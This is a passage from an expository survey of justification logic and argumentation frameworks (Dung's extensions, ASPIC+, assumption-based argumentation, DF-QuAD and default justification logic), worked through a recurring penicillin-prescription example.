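In the second model, x does not even justify A ∧ A, which is logically equivalent to A, because reasons attach to sentences rather than to the facts they express. Similarly, Fermat's Last Theorem is logically equivalent to 0 = 0, since both are provable, but a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent who has x as a reason for A can reach A ∧ A by a further step, which is recorded in the longer term [[c·x]·x].

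Models can also show that a true belief rests on a bad reason. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a man believes that the late prime minister's surname began with B. He is right, because the prime minister was Campbell-Bannerman (Russell counts the name under B), but he believes it because he thinks the prime minister was Balfour. Let S be the statement about the surname, w the wrong reason and r the right one. The assumptions are w:S, r:S and r:S → S. The last two imply S, and S implies w:S → S, so the wrong reason appears to guarantee the truth of S just as the right one does.

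Without the assumption r:S, w:S → S no longer follows, so the apparent reliability of w came entirely from r. The encyclopedia entry describes a model with one world, no accessible worlds and S false, in which w is relevant evidence for S and r is not. In this model, w:S is true because no accessible world contradicts it, and r:S → S is true because r:S is false. But w:S → S is false, because w:S is true and S is false.

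### Knowing everything that follows

The epistemic axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B), together with the rule that agents know all logical truths, implies that an agent who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, however long the proof. Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. For example, anyone who knew the rules of chess would know whether White can always avoid losing, and anyone who knew the product of two large primes would know the primes.

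Many proposed remedies filter the agent's knowledge. In awareness models, for example, an agent knows only those consequences that are on a list of statements it is aware of. Such an agent may know A ∧ B without knowing A, and so fail at the simplest kind of reasoning. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, object that these filters also cannot explain the difference between chess and tic-tac-toe. The rules settle both games in principle, but people can work out a safe strategy only for tic-tac-toe. The games differ in how much effort this takes, so explaining the difference requires a way to measure effort.

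*Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2009) measures logical omniscience by comparing the length of a claim that an agent knows F with the length of a proof of F. A system passes the basic test if, for every valid claim of this kind, F has a proof whose length is within some fixed polynomial of the claim's length, such as its square. The strong test also requires an algorithm that finds the proof in polynomial time.

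The formula □F is only one symbol longer than F, so an epistemic logic could pass either test only if all its theorems had short proofs. Artemov and Kuznets show that passing the basic test would imply NP = coNP, and passing the strong one would imply P = NP. Neither equality has been proved or disproved, but most researchers expect both to be false.

Justification logic passes both tests, because t:F includes t, and a long argument needs a long term. The term is what they call a "symbolic footprint" of the proof, which an algorithm can use to reconstruct the proof quickly. Because a short constant could hide any amount of information if the list defining it were infinite, they also require each knowledge claim to state the finite part of the list that it relies on.

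Writing a reason as a term shows the effort of reasoning but does not reduce it, so a person who could not follow a very long proof will not understand much of its term either.

### Two terms for the penicillin case

In the penicillin case, the agent starts with reasons for its facts and rules. Let "lab" name the laboratory report, "note" the old entry in the file and "test" the later allergy test, and let each rule's label also name the reason for accepting the rule. Before the allergy test arrives, the assumptions are

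lab:T, note:N, r1:(T → P), r2:(N → G), r3:(G → ¬P).

One application gives the term for prescribing penicillin, and two give the term for the opposite advice:

- [r1·lab]:P
- [r2·note]:G, and from that [r3·[r2·note]]:¬P

A doctor can see from these terms that the first piece of advice depends on the laboratory report and one rule, and the second depends on the old note and two rules. Each term matches a branch of the trace in the previous section.

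In JT or LP, the two conclusions imply P and ¬P by factivity. The assumptions are therefore inconsistent, and in classical logic any statement follows from them. Restoring consistency requires dropping at least one assumption, but the logic does not determine which.

J has no factivity axiom, so both formulas can hold without contradiction. They fairly describe the agent's position, since it has a reason to prescribe and a reason not to. But the grammar can't express that r3 outranks r1, because the available operations only combine reasons and check them.

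Even in J, there is a hidden cost. By internalisation there is a term d for the logical truth P → (¬P → ⊥), where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Applying d to the two reasons gives

·[r3·[r2·note]]]:⊥

so the agent has a justification for a contradiction. One more application produces a justification for any statement whatsoever. The models give the same verdict. P and ¬P would both have to be true at every world the agent considers possible, and this can happen only if there are no such worlds. A variant of J called JD rules out these agents with the axiom t:⊥ → ⊥, but then the penicillin assumptions are inconsistent again.

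The negative allergy test does not help. Rule r4 has a natural translation, since formulas can mention terms:

r4:(K → ¬(r2:(N → G)))

Together with test:K, this gives [r4·test] as a reason to believe that r2 does not justify the step from the note to an allergy. The undercut is now explicit, which is more than an ordinary derivation tree offers. It has no effect, though. In J, the assumption r2:(N → G) remains in force beside it, and so does the term for ¬P. With factivity, the undercut simply contradicts that assumption. The sum axiom even guarantees that the old reason survives being pooled with the new evidence:

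 + test]:¬P

If we write the exception into the rule, as r2:((N ∧ ¬K) → G), the agent needs a reason to believe ¬K before it can infer an allergy. It has no such reason when the file contains only the note, so it would not issue the warning. The original case depends on a presumption that later evidence can remove. J, JT and LP cannot represent such a presumption because they are monotonic, but Pandžić's default justification logic extends them with terms that can defeat one another.

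### Reasons for a particular listener

So far the logic has described only one agent, but different people accept different reasons. Labelling each term with the agent who accepts it lets the logic describe what one agent learns about another's reasons. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol by which someone proves that they know a password without revealing it. Afterwards the verifier has a justification for "the prover knows the password", but none for any statement of the form "t is the prover's reason".

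Explanation usually aims to give the listener a usable reason. *Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) models it as a conversation. An explanation is a tree of statements with the claim at its root, and the listener understands it if a single justification of the claim also justifies every part of the explanation.

The listener tries to build this justification from reasons they already have. For each premise, they insert the term for their reason, or a variable if they have none. If they cannot justify the step from the premises to a conclusion, they use a variable for the justification of that conclusion. They understand the explanation exactly when the finished term contains no variables.

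Luo and colleagues drop the application axiom for this purpose. Under that axiom, a listener who has reasons for A → B and for A already has a reason for B, and so never needs to hear the explanation. Real listeners often have both reasons but haven't combined them.

In one example, a user asks a chatbot why he should drink more water. The chatbot replies that illness can cause fluid loss, which drinking water makes up for. The user marks the statement that he is ill with a 1, and the fluid loss and the conclusion with a 0. The chatbot can infer that he accepts that he is ill, but not that illness leads to fluid loss. It can't infer whether he accepts the step from fluid loss to drinking more water, since he may have rejected the conclusion only because he rejected the fluid loss.

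The chatbot can now fill the gap or start again from the original question. It chooses the explanation with the fewest parts that the user might be unable to justify. If explanations tie, it chooses the one with the fewest steps. Here it argues instead that illness makes people thirsty and that thirsty people should drink. The user has a reason t to believe he is ill, a reason s for the link to thirst and a reason r for the link to drinking. He combines these into the term r·(s·t), which has no gaps, and the conversation ends.

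The main theorem is that if the explainer is aware of an explanation of the claim that the listener would understand, then some conversation that follows these rules ends with the listener having a justification for the claim. The proof assumes that each claim has only finitely many explanations and that the listener's feedback is truthful. Truthful feedback ensures that the explainer never rules out the explanation that would work.

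Luo and colleagues prove a property of their model but do not test it on people. Their notion of understanding is demanding because complete justifications in the model are factive, so nobody can understand an explanation that contains a false premise. In ordinary life, people often understand mistaken explanations. The notion is also lenient, because a doctor who accepts the laboratory result and r1 can build r1·lab for the penicillin advice, and so counts as understanding the advice without ever hearing about the old note. The paper leaves for future work whether listeners accept what they understand. For example, a police officer may understand that a driver was speeding to get to a party without accepting that as an excuse.

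The speeding driver has explained what he did but not justified it. Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, express this distinction by adding the formula t◁F, where t explains F, to the usual t:F, where t justifies F. A justification in their sense has to appeal to a norm, such as a law or a contract, while an explanation only makes the event understandable. A company that misses a delivery date can explain that its own supplier was late, but if its contract doesn't allow for that, the customer still has a legitimate complaint.

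Their application axioms distinguish reasons that justify from reasons that only explain. If s and t both justify, so does s·t, but if either only explains, s·t only explains. A chain of reasons therefore doesn't count as a justification if any link in it only explains.

Letia and Groza also keep the sum axiom for justifications but omit it for explanations. They reason that participants know the norms in advance, while explanations emerge during a dialogue and may conflict. They say that this makes reasoning about explanations non-monotonic, but omitting the axiom only means that an explanation combined with another might no longer explain the same statement. The axioms contain no rule for withdrawing t◁F once the agent has derived it, so a separate procedure chooses between conflicting conclusions by comparing the strength of the commitments behind them.

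## How does an argumentation framework weigh reasons for and against a statement?

An argumentation framework represents arguments and the attacks between them, and a stated rule determines which arguments an agent can accept together. Justification logic can represent both a reason to prescribe penicillin and a reason not to, but it doesn't let one defeat the other.

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) sets out the basic theory. Dung wanted an exact account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In Dung's example, two people from warring countries argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the second speaker's government refuses to recognise the first speaker's government. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, which leaves neither ahead. The first then adds that the second speaker's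 government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. The first speaker wins if nobody answers this last argument.

### Dung's definitions

An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of them. The pair (B, A) means that B attacks A. Dung ignores the content of the arguments, so whether an argument is accepted depends only on the pattern of attacks.

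A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S. It defends an argument A if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, so someone who held exactly those arguments could answer every objection to them. Dung defines four kinds of extension on this basis:

| Extension | Condition |
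|---|---|
| Complete | It is admissible and contains every argument it defends. |
| Grounded | It is the smallest complete extension. |
| Preferred | It is admissible, and no larger admissible set contains it. |
| Stable | It is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. |

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Every stable extension is also preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension. The simplest such framework has a single argument that attacks itself. Its only admissible set is the empty set, which is not stable because it does not attack that argument.

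Dung finds the grounded extension using a function F that takes a set S of arguments and returns every argument S defends. F(∅) contains the arguments that nothing attacks, since they need no defence. Applying F again adds the arguments those defend, and so on. In a finite framework, the set eventually stops growing and is then the grounded extension.

### Labelling the arguments

The same calculation is easier to follow as a labelling. *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (2024) gives the procedure, which uses the labels IN (accepted), OUT (rejected) and UNDEC (undecided):

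1. Label IN every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Label OUT every argument that an IN argument attacks.
3. Label IN every argument whose attackers are all OUT.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add no more labels.
5. Label everything that remains UNDEC.

In the penicillin case, argument A comes from the positive infection test. Argument B, from the old allergy note, attacks A, and argument C, from the later allergy test, attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is IN. C attacks B, so B is OUT. A's only attacker is OUT, so A is IN. The grounded extension is {A, C}.

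Before the allergy test comes back, the agent doesn't have C. Without C, nothing attacks B, so B is IN, A is OUT and the grounded extension is {B}. The attacks in this example form a chain with no loops, so all four definitions give the same answer at each stage.

A is IN only because C attacks B, so the labelled framework includes the allergy, which the derivation tree for the prescription leaves out. It also records the losing argument, B, which a doctor may want to see.

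Anyone can check that a labelling is complete by testing one argument at a time, without repeating the procedure that produced it. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) defines a complete labelling as one in which an argument is IN exactly when all its attackers are OUT, and OUT exactly when at least one attacker is IN. The grounded labelling is the complete labelling with the smallest set of IN arguments. An agent with a question about one argument may not need the whole labelling. *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach* (2022) describes an algorithm that stops when it reaches that argument.

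### When the extensions disagree

*Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (Hunter, 2018) describes a patient with high blood pressure who could take a diuretic or a beta blocker, but not both. The argument for the diuretic (X) and the argument for the beta blocker (Y) attack each other.

| Kind of extension | Extensions for X and Y |
|---|---|
| Complete | ∅, {X} and {Y} |
| Grounded | ∅ |
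| Preferred | {X} and {Y} |
| Stable | {X} and {Y} |

Each argument has an attacker, so the labelling procedure cannot start and labels both UNDEC. An agent that follows the grounded extension recommends neither drug, an attitude logicians call sceptical. A credulous agent follows a preferred extension and may recommend either drug, because each argument counters the other's attack.

Hunter's patient also has emphysema, which rules out beta blockers. This adds a third argument, which attacks Y and is not itself attacked. Under every definition, Y is now OUT and X is IN. The quarrel about the negotiations has the same structure, with the charge of terrorism as the third argument.

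A sceptical agent can accept more arguments than the grounded extension contains. Suppose, before anyone mentions emphysema, that argument W recommends a check-up for side effects and argument V objects that the patient will not be taking any drug. V attacks W, and X and Y both attack V. There are two preferred extensions, {X, W} and {Y, W}, so the patient needs the check-up whichever drug the doctor chooses. But the grounded extension is still empty, because the procedure never rejects V. Dung notes that the arguments common to all preferred extensions can go beyond the grounded extension.

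An argumentation framework does not determine which kind of extension to use. The grounded extension suits an agent that should act only on undisputed grounds, but such an agent may leave a patient untreated because it cannot choose between two equally good treatments. Experiments are needed to find out whether people accept the arguments that these definitions select.

### Inside an argument

Dung's theory takes the arguments and attacks as given, so another theory has to supply them. Hunter writes an argument as a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where Φ is a set of premises and α is a claim that follows from them. This notation resembles Pollock's notation for reasons. The pair contains less information than a trace does, because there may be several proofs of α from Φ and the pair does not specify which one the agent used.

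Pollock's rebuttals attack an argument's conclusion, and his undercuts attack its inference step. An opponent can also deny a premise, which many researchers call undermining. In the penicillin case, B rebuts A and C undercuts B. Evidence that the laboratory had mixed up two patients' samples would undermine A.

The word "undercut" causes confusion in this literature. Hunter uses it for an attack on an argument's premises, and so does Schweimeier and Schroeder's *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*. In Pollock's sense, someone who undercuts an argument may accept all its premises. For example, the old note is in the file, and C is consistent with that.

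### Building arguments from rules in ASPIC+

ASPIC+ is a widely used framework for building arguments from rules and working out the attacks between them. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) describes a version with two kinds of rule. Anyone who accepts the premises of a strict rule must accept its conclusion no matter what, while a defeasible rule requires this only if there is no good reason against the conclusion. Each defeasible rule has a name, so that an argument can conclude that the rule does not apply. The stored facts are either axioms, which cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can.

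Every stored fact is an argument for itself. If the agent has arguments for all the premises of a rule, it can join them with the rule to make an argument for the rule's conclusion. The smaller arguments become sub-arguments of the larger one.

In the penicillin case, let the three facts be axioms and the four rules defeasible. Each fact gives a one-line argument, and the rules give four more:

| Argument | Sub-argument | Rule | Conclusion |
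|---|---|---|---|
| A | T | r1 | P: prescribe penicillin |
| B′ | N | r2 | G: the patient is allergic |
| B | B′ | r3 | ¬P: do not prescribe |
| C | K | r4 | r2 does not apply |

A and B rebut each other. C undercuts B′ at the step that uses r2, and therefore also undercuts B, which contains that step.

Modgil and Prakken restrict attacks in two ways. First, an argument can attack only through its final conclusion. Suppose one argument concludes that Tweety flies because it is a bird, and another concludes that Tweety doesn't fly because it is a penguin. The penguin argument attacks the bird argument. If we extend the penguin argument by adding that animals that don't fly have no wings, the longer argument ends in a claim about wings and attacks nothing in the bird argument. Without this restriction, every extension of an attacking argument would also be an attacker, and with full classical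 logic there would be infinitely many. Second, an attack can target only the fallible parts of an argument, which are ordinary premises, defeasible steps and the conclusions of defeasible steps.

### How a priority decides a conflict

In the penicillin case, the Dung framework had an attack from B to A but none from A to B. ASPIC+ derives this one-way attack from the ranking of r3 above r1. Modgil and Prakken distinguish an attack from a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds. A rebuttal succeeds unless the attacking argument ranks below the argument it attacks. The labelling procedure then uses only the defeats.

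The "last-link" principle ranks two arguments by the last defeasible rule in each. A ends with r1 and B ends with r3. Since r3 outranks r1, B outranks A. A's attack on B therefore fails, and B's attack on A succeeds.

An undercut succeeds whatever the ranking, so C would defeat B′ even if r2 outranked r4. Modgil and Prakken reason that an undercut already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so a ranking that overrode it would contradict that preference. Someone who disagrees with C has to argue against it, for example by arguing that the allergy test was unreliable.

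The choice of the last-link principle affects the result here. The main alternative, the "weakest-link" principle, compares all the defeasible rules in the two arguments. In the older of the two versions that Modgil and Prakken discuss, A ranks below B only if some rule in A is weaker than every rule in B. The penicillin case has no ranking between r1 and r2, so A does not rank below B. Before the allergy test arrives, A and B therefore defeat each other and the grounded extension contains neither, so the agent gives no advice when it should give a warning.

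Roos (2022) notes in *On Resolving Conflicts Between Arguments* that legal reasoning often compares last rules too, and that ranking rules takes less work than ranking arguments. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, but up to 2ⁿ sets of rules, each of which could make up an argument. For the four penicillin rules, that is 6 pairs of rules, compared with up to 120 pairs of arguments. Roos uses the ranking to construct a new argument that undercuts the losing rule, so the reason for its defeat becomes an argument too. An algorithm based on a Doyle-style truth maintenance system can then find the undefeated arguments in time proportional to the size of the problem.

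### Putting the doubt into assumptions

In assumption-based argumentation, only assumptions can be attacked, not rules. Each assumption has a contrary, a statement that counts against it. An argument derives a conclusion from a set of assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its conclusion is the contrary of one of that argument's assumptions.

For the penicillin case, let a1 be the assumption that r1 is sound for this patient and a2 the same assumption about r2, as in de Kleer's labels. The rules become:

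- T and a1 yield P.
- N and a2 yield G.
- G yields ¬P.

Let ¬P be the contrary of a1, and K the contrary of a2. The argument for ¬P assumes a2 and attacks the argument for P, which assumes a1. The argument for P does not attack back, because P is not the contrary of any assumption. When the allergy test arrives, K is a fact that needs no assumptions, so the argument for K attacks a2 and nothing can attack that argument. This changes the advice exactly as before.

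The modeller has encoded the ranking of r3 over r1 in the choice of contraries. This is compact, and only one form of attack remains, but the reader can't see the ranking directly. Modgil and Prakken treat assumption-based argumentation as a special case of ASPIC+.

Many systems write assumptions as "not p", meaning that there is no evidence for p. Schweimeier and Schroeder explain the danger of this with an example from John McCarthy. A school bus is allowed to cross a railway line if no train is coming. If the rule's premise is "not train", a driver whose view is blocked is allowed to cross, because there is no evidence of a train. The safer rule requires evidence that there is no train. An argument can therefore survive every known attack because nobody has looked for the evidence that would defeat it.

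### Consistency and closure

Building arguments from rules adds the risk that the accepted arguments may contradict each other. Modgil and Prakken discuss an example in which an expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, while a three-year-old says that it isn't a Stradivarius. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the attack fails because the expert is more reliable. The expert's argument doesn't attack the child's, because its final conclusion is only that the violin is expensive. Since neither argument defeats the other, a poorly designed system accepts both, and so accepts that the violin is and is not a Stradivarius.

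The mistake was to leave out a sub-argument of the expert's argument. This sub-argument concludes that the violin is a Stradivarius, and it defeats the child's argument. Modgil and Prakken add a second safeguard by not counting a set of arguments as conflict-free if it contains an attack, even one that fails.

Researchers use "rationality postulates" to rule out results like this. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) lists four:

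- **Sub-argument closure:** anyone who accepts an argument accepts all its sub-arguments.
- **Closure under strict rules:** anyone who accepts the premises of a strict rule accepts its conclusion.
- **Direct consistency:** no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- **Indirect consistency:** no contradiction appears after adding everything that follows by strict rules.

The need for indirect consistency is the hardest to see. The following hospital example uses a pattern of three defeasible rules from Roos. The drug chart suggests that a patient did not receive ibuprofen. A nurse's note suggests that the patient did not receive paracetamol. The patient's fever has gone down, which suggests that they received one or the other. No two of these conclusions contradict each other, so a system that checks only for direct contradictions will accept all three, although they cannot all be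 true.

To detect the conflict, the system's strict rules must let it infer the negation of each conclusion from the other two. "No ibuprofen" and "one or the other" together yield "paracetamol", which rebuts the conclusion from the nurse's note. Similar arguments rebut the other two conclusions. If none of the three outranks another, the grounded extension leaves them all undecided, and each preferred extension accepts two and rejects the third.

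Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ satisfies the four postulates for all the extensions described above, under certain conditions. For example, the axioms must be consistent, and the strict rules must work in every direction, as they do in the ward example. The ranking of arguments must also be "reasonable", which the last-link and weakest-link rankings are. The penicillin case has no strict rules, so it easily satisfies the postulates.

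The proof relies on the ban on attacking the conclusion of a strict step. This ban can be awkward in a debate, because someone who is sure that a strictly derived conclusion is false, but not which premise is wrong, has to construct an argument against one of the premises. A variant called ASPIC− lifts the ban, but *Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal* (2020) reports that it satisfies closure and indirect consistency only for the grounded extension. The paper modifies ASPIC− so that it satisfies both properties beyond the grounded extension, but only for arguments without rankings.

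Classical logic causes a further problem. In J, the conflicting reasons about penicillin produced a justification for every statement. If the strict rules of an argumentation system include all of classical logic, A and B can likewise combine into an argument for anything, such as that another patient does not need insulin, which could interfere with that patient's treatment. Two more postulates address this. Non-interference requires that unrelated sets of information not affect each other's conclusions, and crash resistance requires that a local contradiction not spoil the conclusions drawn from everything else.

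Deleting arguments that contain a contradiction solves this problem in simple systems but can break closure once arguments are ranked. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) found no earlier ASPIC-style system that handled rankings and undercuts and met all the consistency, closure and non-interference requirements for preferred extensions without deleting such arguments, and it aims to provide one.

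### Degrees of strength

Labels don't distinguish an argument that barely survives from one that nobody has challenged, and Dung's framework has no way to represent one argument supporting another. Quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks add degrees of strength and a support relation. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) defines such a framework as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and an initial strength for each argument, which many researchers call its base score. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters. If there are no loops, the calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, then moves on to the arguments they attack or support.

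DF-QuAD is one of the most common formulas. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, set it out in two steps. The first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of all the attackers into a single number vₐ, and does the same for the supporters to get vₛ. In compact form, the combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. Two attackers with a strength of 0.5 each therefore combine to 0.75. The second step adjusts the base score v₀:

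- if vₐ ≥ vₛ, the strength is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ);
- if vₐ < vₛ, the strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ).

A surplus of attack thus moves the strength towards 0 and a surplus of support moves it towards 1, in proportion to the surplus.

Suppose that A, B and C have base scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Argument | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| C | nothing attacks or supports it | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.08 |
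| A | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.08 | 0.552 |

Without C, B keeps its full strength of 0.8 and A falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12. The order agrees with the labels because A is stronger than B when C is present and weaker when C is absent. With C present, B still has a strength of 0.08, which slightly reduces A's strength. If a second positive infection test then supports A with a strength of 0.5, A rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.08) = 0.768.

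DF-QuAD replaced an earlier formula, QuAD, which could make an argument's strength jump suddenly. Rago, Toni and colleagues explain in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* that QuAD could give an argument with very strong attackers a strength of 0, then a much higher strength as soon as it gained one weak supporter. With DF-QuAD, an argument with a base score of 0.8 and an attacker of strength 1 also has a strength of 0, but adding a supporter of strength 0.01 raises it only to 0.008.

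Engineers have used QuAD to compare designs. One example from Rago, Toni and colleagues concerns whether a building's management system or its occupants should control the ventilation. One argument for central control is that it saves energy. Another is that elderly occupants need simple controls, but three arguments attack this one, including that the building is meant for young professionals. With every base score at 0.5, QuAD and DF-QuAD both score central control at about 0.77 and user control at 0.5. Still, Kampik and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real applications of these frameworks were only beginning.

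### Where the base scores come from

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to set the base scores. It isn't clear whether the 0.8 for B measures the reliability of the old note, the chance that the patient is allergic, or the harm that an allergic reaction would do. Clancey found these meanings mixed together in MYCIN's weights. The choice of base score can also decide whether the agent prescribes the drug. If C, the negative allergy test, has base score c and the other scores stay the same, A's strength is 0.12 + 0.48c. Suppose the agent prescribes only when A's strength exceeds 0.5. It then prescribes the drug if c is 0.9, but withholds it if c is 0.7, because A's strength is only 0.456.

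*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) works through a warranty example and acknowledges that its base scores were chosen to illustrate the method, with no rubric, calibration or rating study behind them. It describes the resulting strengths as comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities. In its implementation, the agent that writes an argument also scores it, and the paper suggests having a separate model do the scoring.

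The scores can come from people. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that use expert assessments, users' votes or film critics' reviews. The paper's own method needs only a ranking, because people find it easier to compare the importance of two arguments than to put a number on each. The user can also mark an argument as "much more" important. A function then converts this information into scores spaced over a chosen range.

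Civit and colleagues test the method on a robot that feeds a patient and has to choose between a slow and a fast pace. When all six arguments have a base score of 0.5, the fast pace wins by 0.505 to 0.5. When the user ranks safety far above relaxation and relaxation above enjoyment, the base scores range from 0.8 down to 0.2, and the slow pace wins by 0.54 to 0.40. The user's ranking mostly determines the decision. But the designer still has to choose the range of base scores and how large a difference in score "far above" represents, and Civit and colleagues find that these choices sometimes reverse the result.

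Another reply is to learn the scores from data. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) have a language model write arguments for and against a claim, and train a second model to score them. The claim itself always has a base score of 0.5. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength, and training adjusts the scoring model to bring that strength closer to 1 for true claims, 0 for false ones and 0.5 for uncertain ones.

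This ties the scores only loosely to something outside the modeller's judgment, because the label constrains the final strength and not the individual scores. For example, a claim with one supporter at 0.6 ends up at 0.8, as does a claim with a supporter at 0.9 and an attacker at 0.3. Freedman and colleagues can narrow the range of possible scores by adding training terms that favour similar scores for paraphrases and a given order among arguments.

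A third option is to give every argument the same base score. Rago, Čyras and Toni's adaptation of DF-QuAD in effect uses 0.5. In the penicillin case, this makes C 0.5, B 0.25 and A 0.375. A still scores higher than B, but it falls below the midpoint even though C undercuts A's only attacker. Treating all arguments alike is also a judgment about their strength, and a poor one if a recent allergy test is better evidence than an old note.

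Agreement on the base scores would not settle the matter, since there are many rival formulas. The quadratic energy formula, which *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) sets beside DF-QuAD, subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters. If the result z is negative, the argument's strength is its base score divided by 1 + z². With the original scores for the penicillin case, the two formulas give:

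| Argument | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| A, without C | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Civit and colleagues compared these two formulas and a third, the Euler-based formula, on 30,000 random combinations of rankings and settings for the feeding robot. Quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula chose the same pace in at least 96% of cases. DF-QuAD agreed with each of them in only 81% to 85% of cases, because in DF-QuAD a single attacker with a score near 1 reduces its target's result almost to zero, whatever the target's own score. Civit and colleagues suggest that this behaviour suits safety-critical decisions, where one strong objection should prevail, but makes DF-QuAD less robust when the scores are uncertain.

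## Can one logic both build reasons and let them defeat each other?

Two lines of research use a single logic both to derive conclusions and to settle conflicts between them. Stipe Pandžić adds defeasible rules to the justification logic JT. Antonis Kakas, Francesca Toni and Paolo Mancarella start from ordinary propositional logic and reinterpret its rule of proof by contradiction as the defeat of an argument.

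### Default rules over justification terms

Pandžić (2018), in *A logic of default justifications*, borrows a device from the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default rule lets an agent draw a conclusion as long as the conclusion is consistent with everything the agent has collected so far. Pandžić's rules work on justification formulas and have this form:

from t:F, if (u·t):G is consistent with the rest, conclude (u·t):G.

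In JT, an agent gets the term u·t by combining u:(F → G) with t:F. The default rule builds the same term even though the agent has not established u:(F → G). Pandžić calls this missing formula the rule's warrant, a word from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Each rule has its own u, so a reader who sees u in a term knows that the conclusion depends on that unproved formula.

This avoids a problem that arose for justification logic in the penicillin case. In J, a reason to deny r2:(N → G) had no effect, and adding factivity made it contradict the agent's assumptions. In the new logic, r2:(N → G) is not among the assumptions, so the agent can consistently hold both a defeasible reason and a reason to deny its warrant. The logic can then treat the second as defeating the first.

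### The red table, with warrant and backing

*A logic of defeasible argumentation* (Pandžić 2022) formalises the example of a table that looks red under red light. The agent knows that the table looks red, that the light is red, and that the table was white when it left the factory. Let s, l and f be the agent's respective reasons for believing these facts.

| Rule | Starts from | Adds |
|---|---|---|
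| a | s:Looks | (u·s):Red |
| b | l:Light | (v·l):¬(u:(Looks → Red)) |
| c | f:White | (w·f):¬Red |

Rule b undercuts rule a by denying rule a's warrant, while rule c rebuts it by supporting the opposite conclusion. Both attacks are expressed as formulas in the same language as the reason they attack.

Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) attacked the idea that formal logic can capture every significant argument. He divided an argument into parts, including the data, the claim, the warrant that connects them and the backing that supports the warrant. Pandžić represents all of Toulmin's parts except the qualifier, a word such as "probably". The data here are s:Looks, the claim is Red and the warrant is u:(Looks → Red). The backing is a short derivation:

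1. x:(¬Red → ¬Looks) is an assumption. If the table were not red, it would not look red.
2. d:((¬Red → ¬Looks) → (Looks → Red)) is a justified logical truth.
3. Application gives (d·x):(Looks → Red), so u is the term d·x.

Red light casts doubt on x because the table would look red under it whatever its colour. Pandžić uses this example to reconcile two accounts of undercutting. ASPIC+ treats an undercut as an attack on a rule, and assumption-based argumentation treats it as an attack on an assumption. The ASPIC+ account fits at the level of the warrant, and the assumption-based account fits at the level of the backing.

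Backing also gives the rationale for a rule somewhere to go, which MYCIN's rules lacked. Somebody still has to write it down.

Pandžić's chapter in Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2021), *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, treats one of Toulmin's examples the same way. Petersen is Swedish, so presumably he is not a Roman Catholic. His parents' emigration from Austria undercuts this inference, and his visit to Saint Eric's Cathedral in Stockholm at Christmas rebuts it.

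### Which reasons survive

The agent first collects reasons without judging them. It applies the rules in some order, skipping any rule whose conclusion contradicts what it already has, until no more apply. In the table example, rules a and c block each other, while b is compatible with either. The four possible orders (a then b, b then a, b then c, c then b) produce two collections. One contains "the table is red", the other contains "the table is not red", and both contain the undercut. Rebutting reasons therefore never end up in the same collection, but an undercut and its target can.

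Acceptance then follows Dung's pattern, with undercutting as the attack. A set of reasons is conflict-free if it undercuts none of its own members. A reason is acceptable relative to a set if the set undercuts everything that undercuts the reason. Pandžić defines admissible, complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions from these two ideas. Rule b's reason undercuts rule a's, and nothing undercuts rule b's. The only preferred extension therefore contains the known facts and the conclusions of b and c, and the agent believes that the table is not red.

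Rebuttal needs no separate clause because it produces an undercut. Suppose an agent has accepted that the patient is allergic (G) and that it should prescribe penicillin (P). If r3 justified G → ¬P, then G → ¬P would be true by factivity, and together with G it would imply ¬P, which contradicts P. The agent can therefore prove that r3 does not justify G → ¬P, and this undercuts every reason built with r3.

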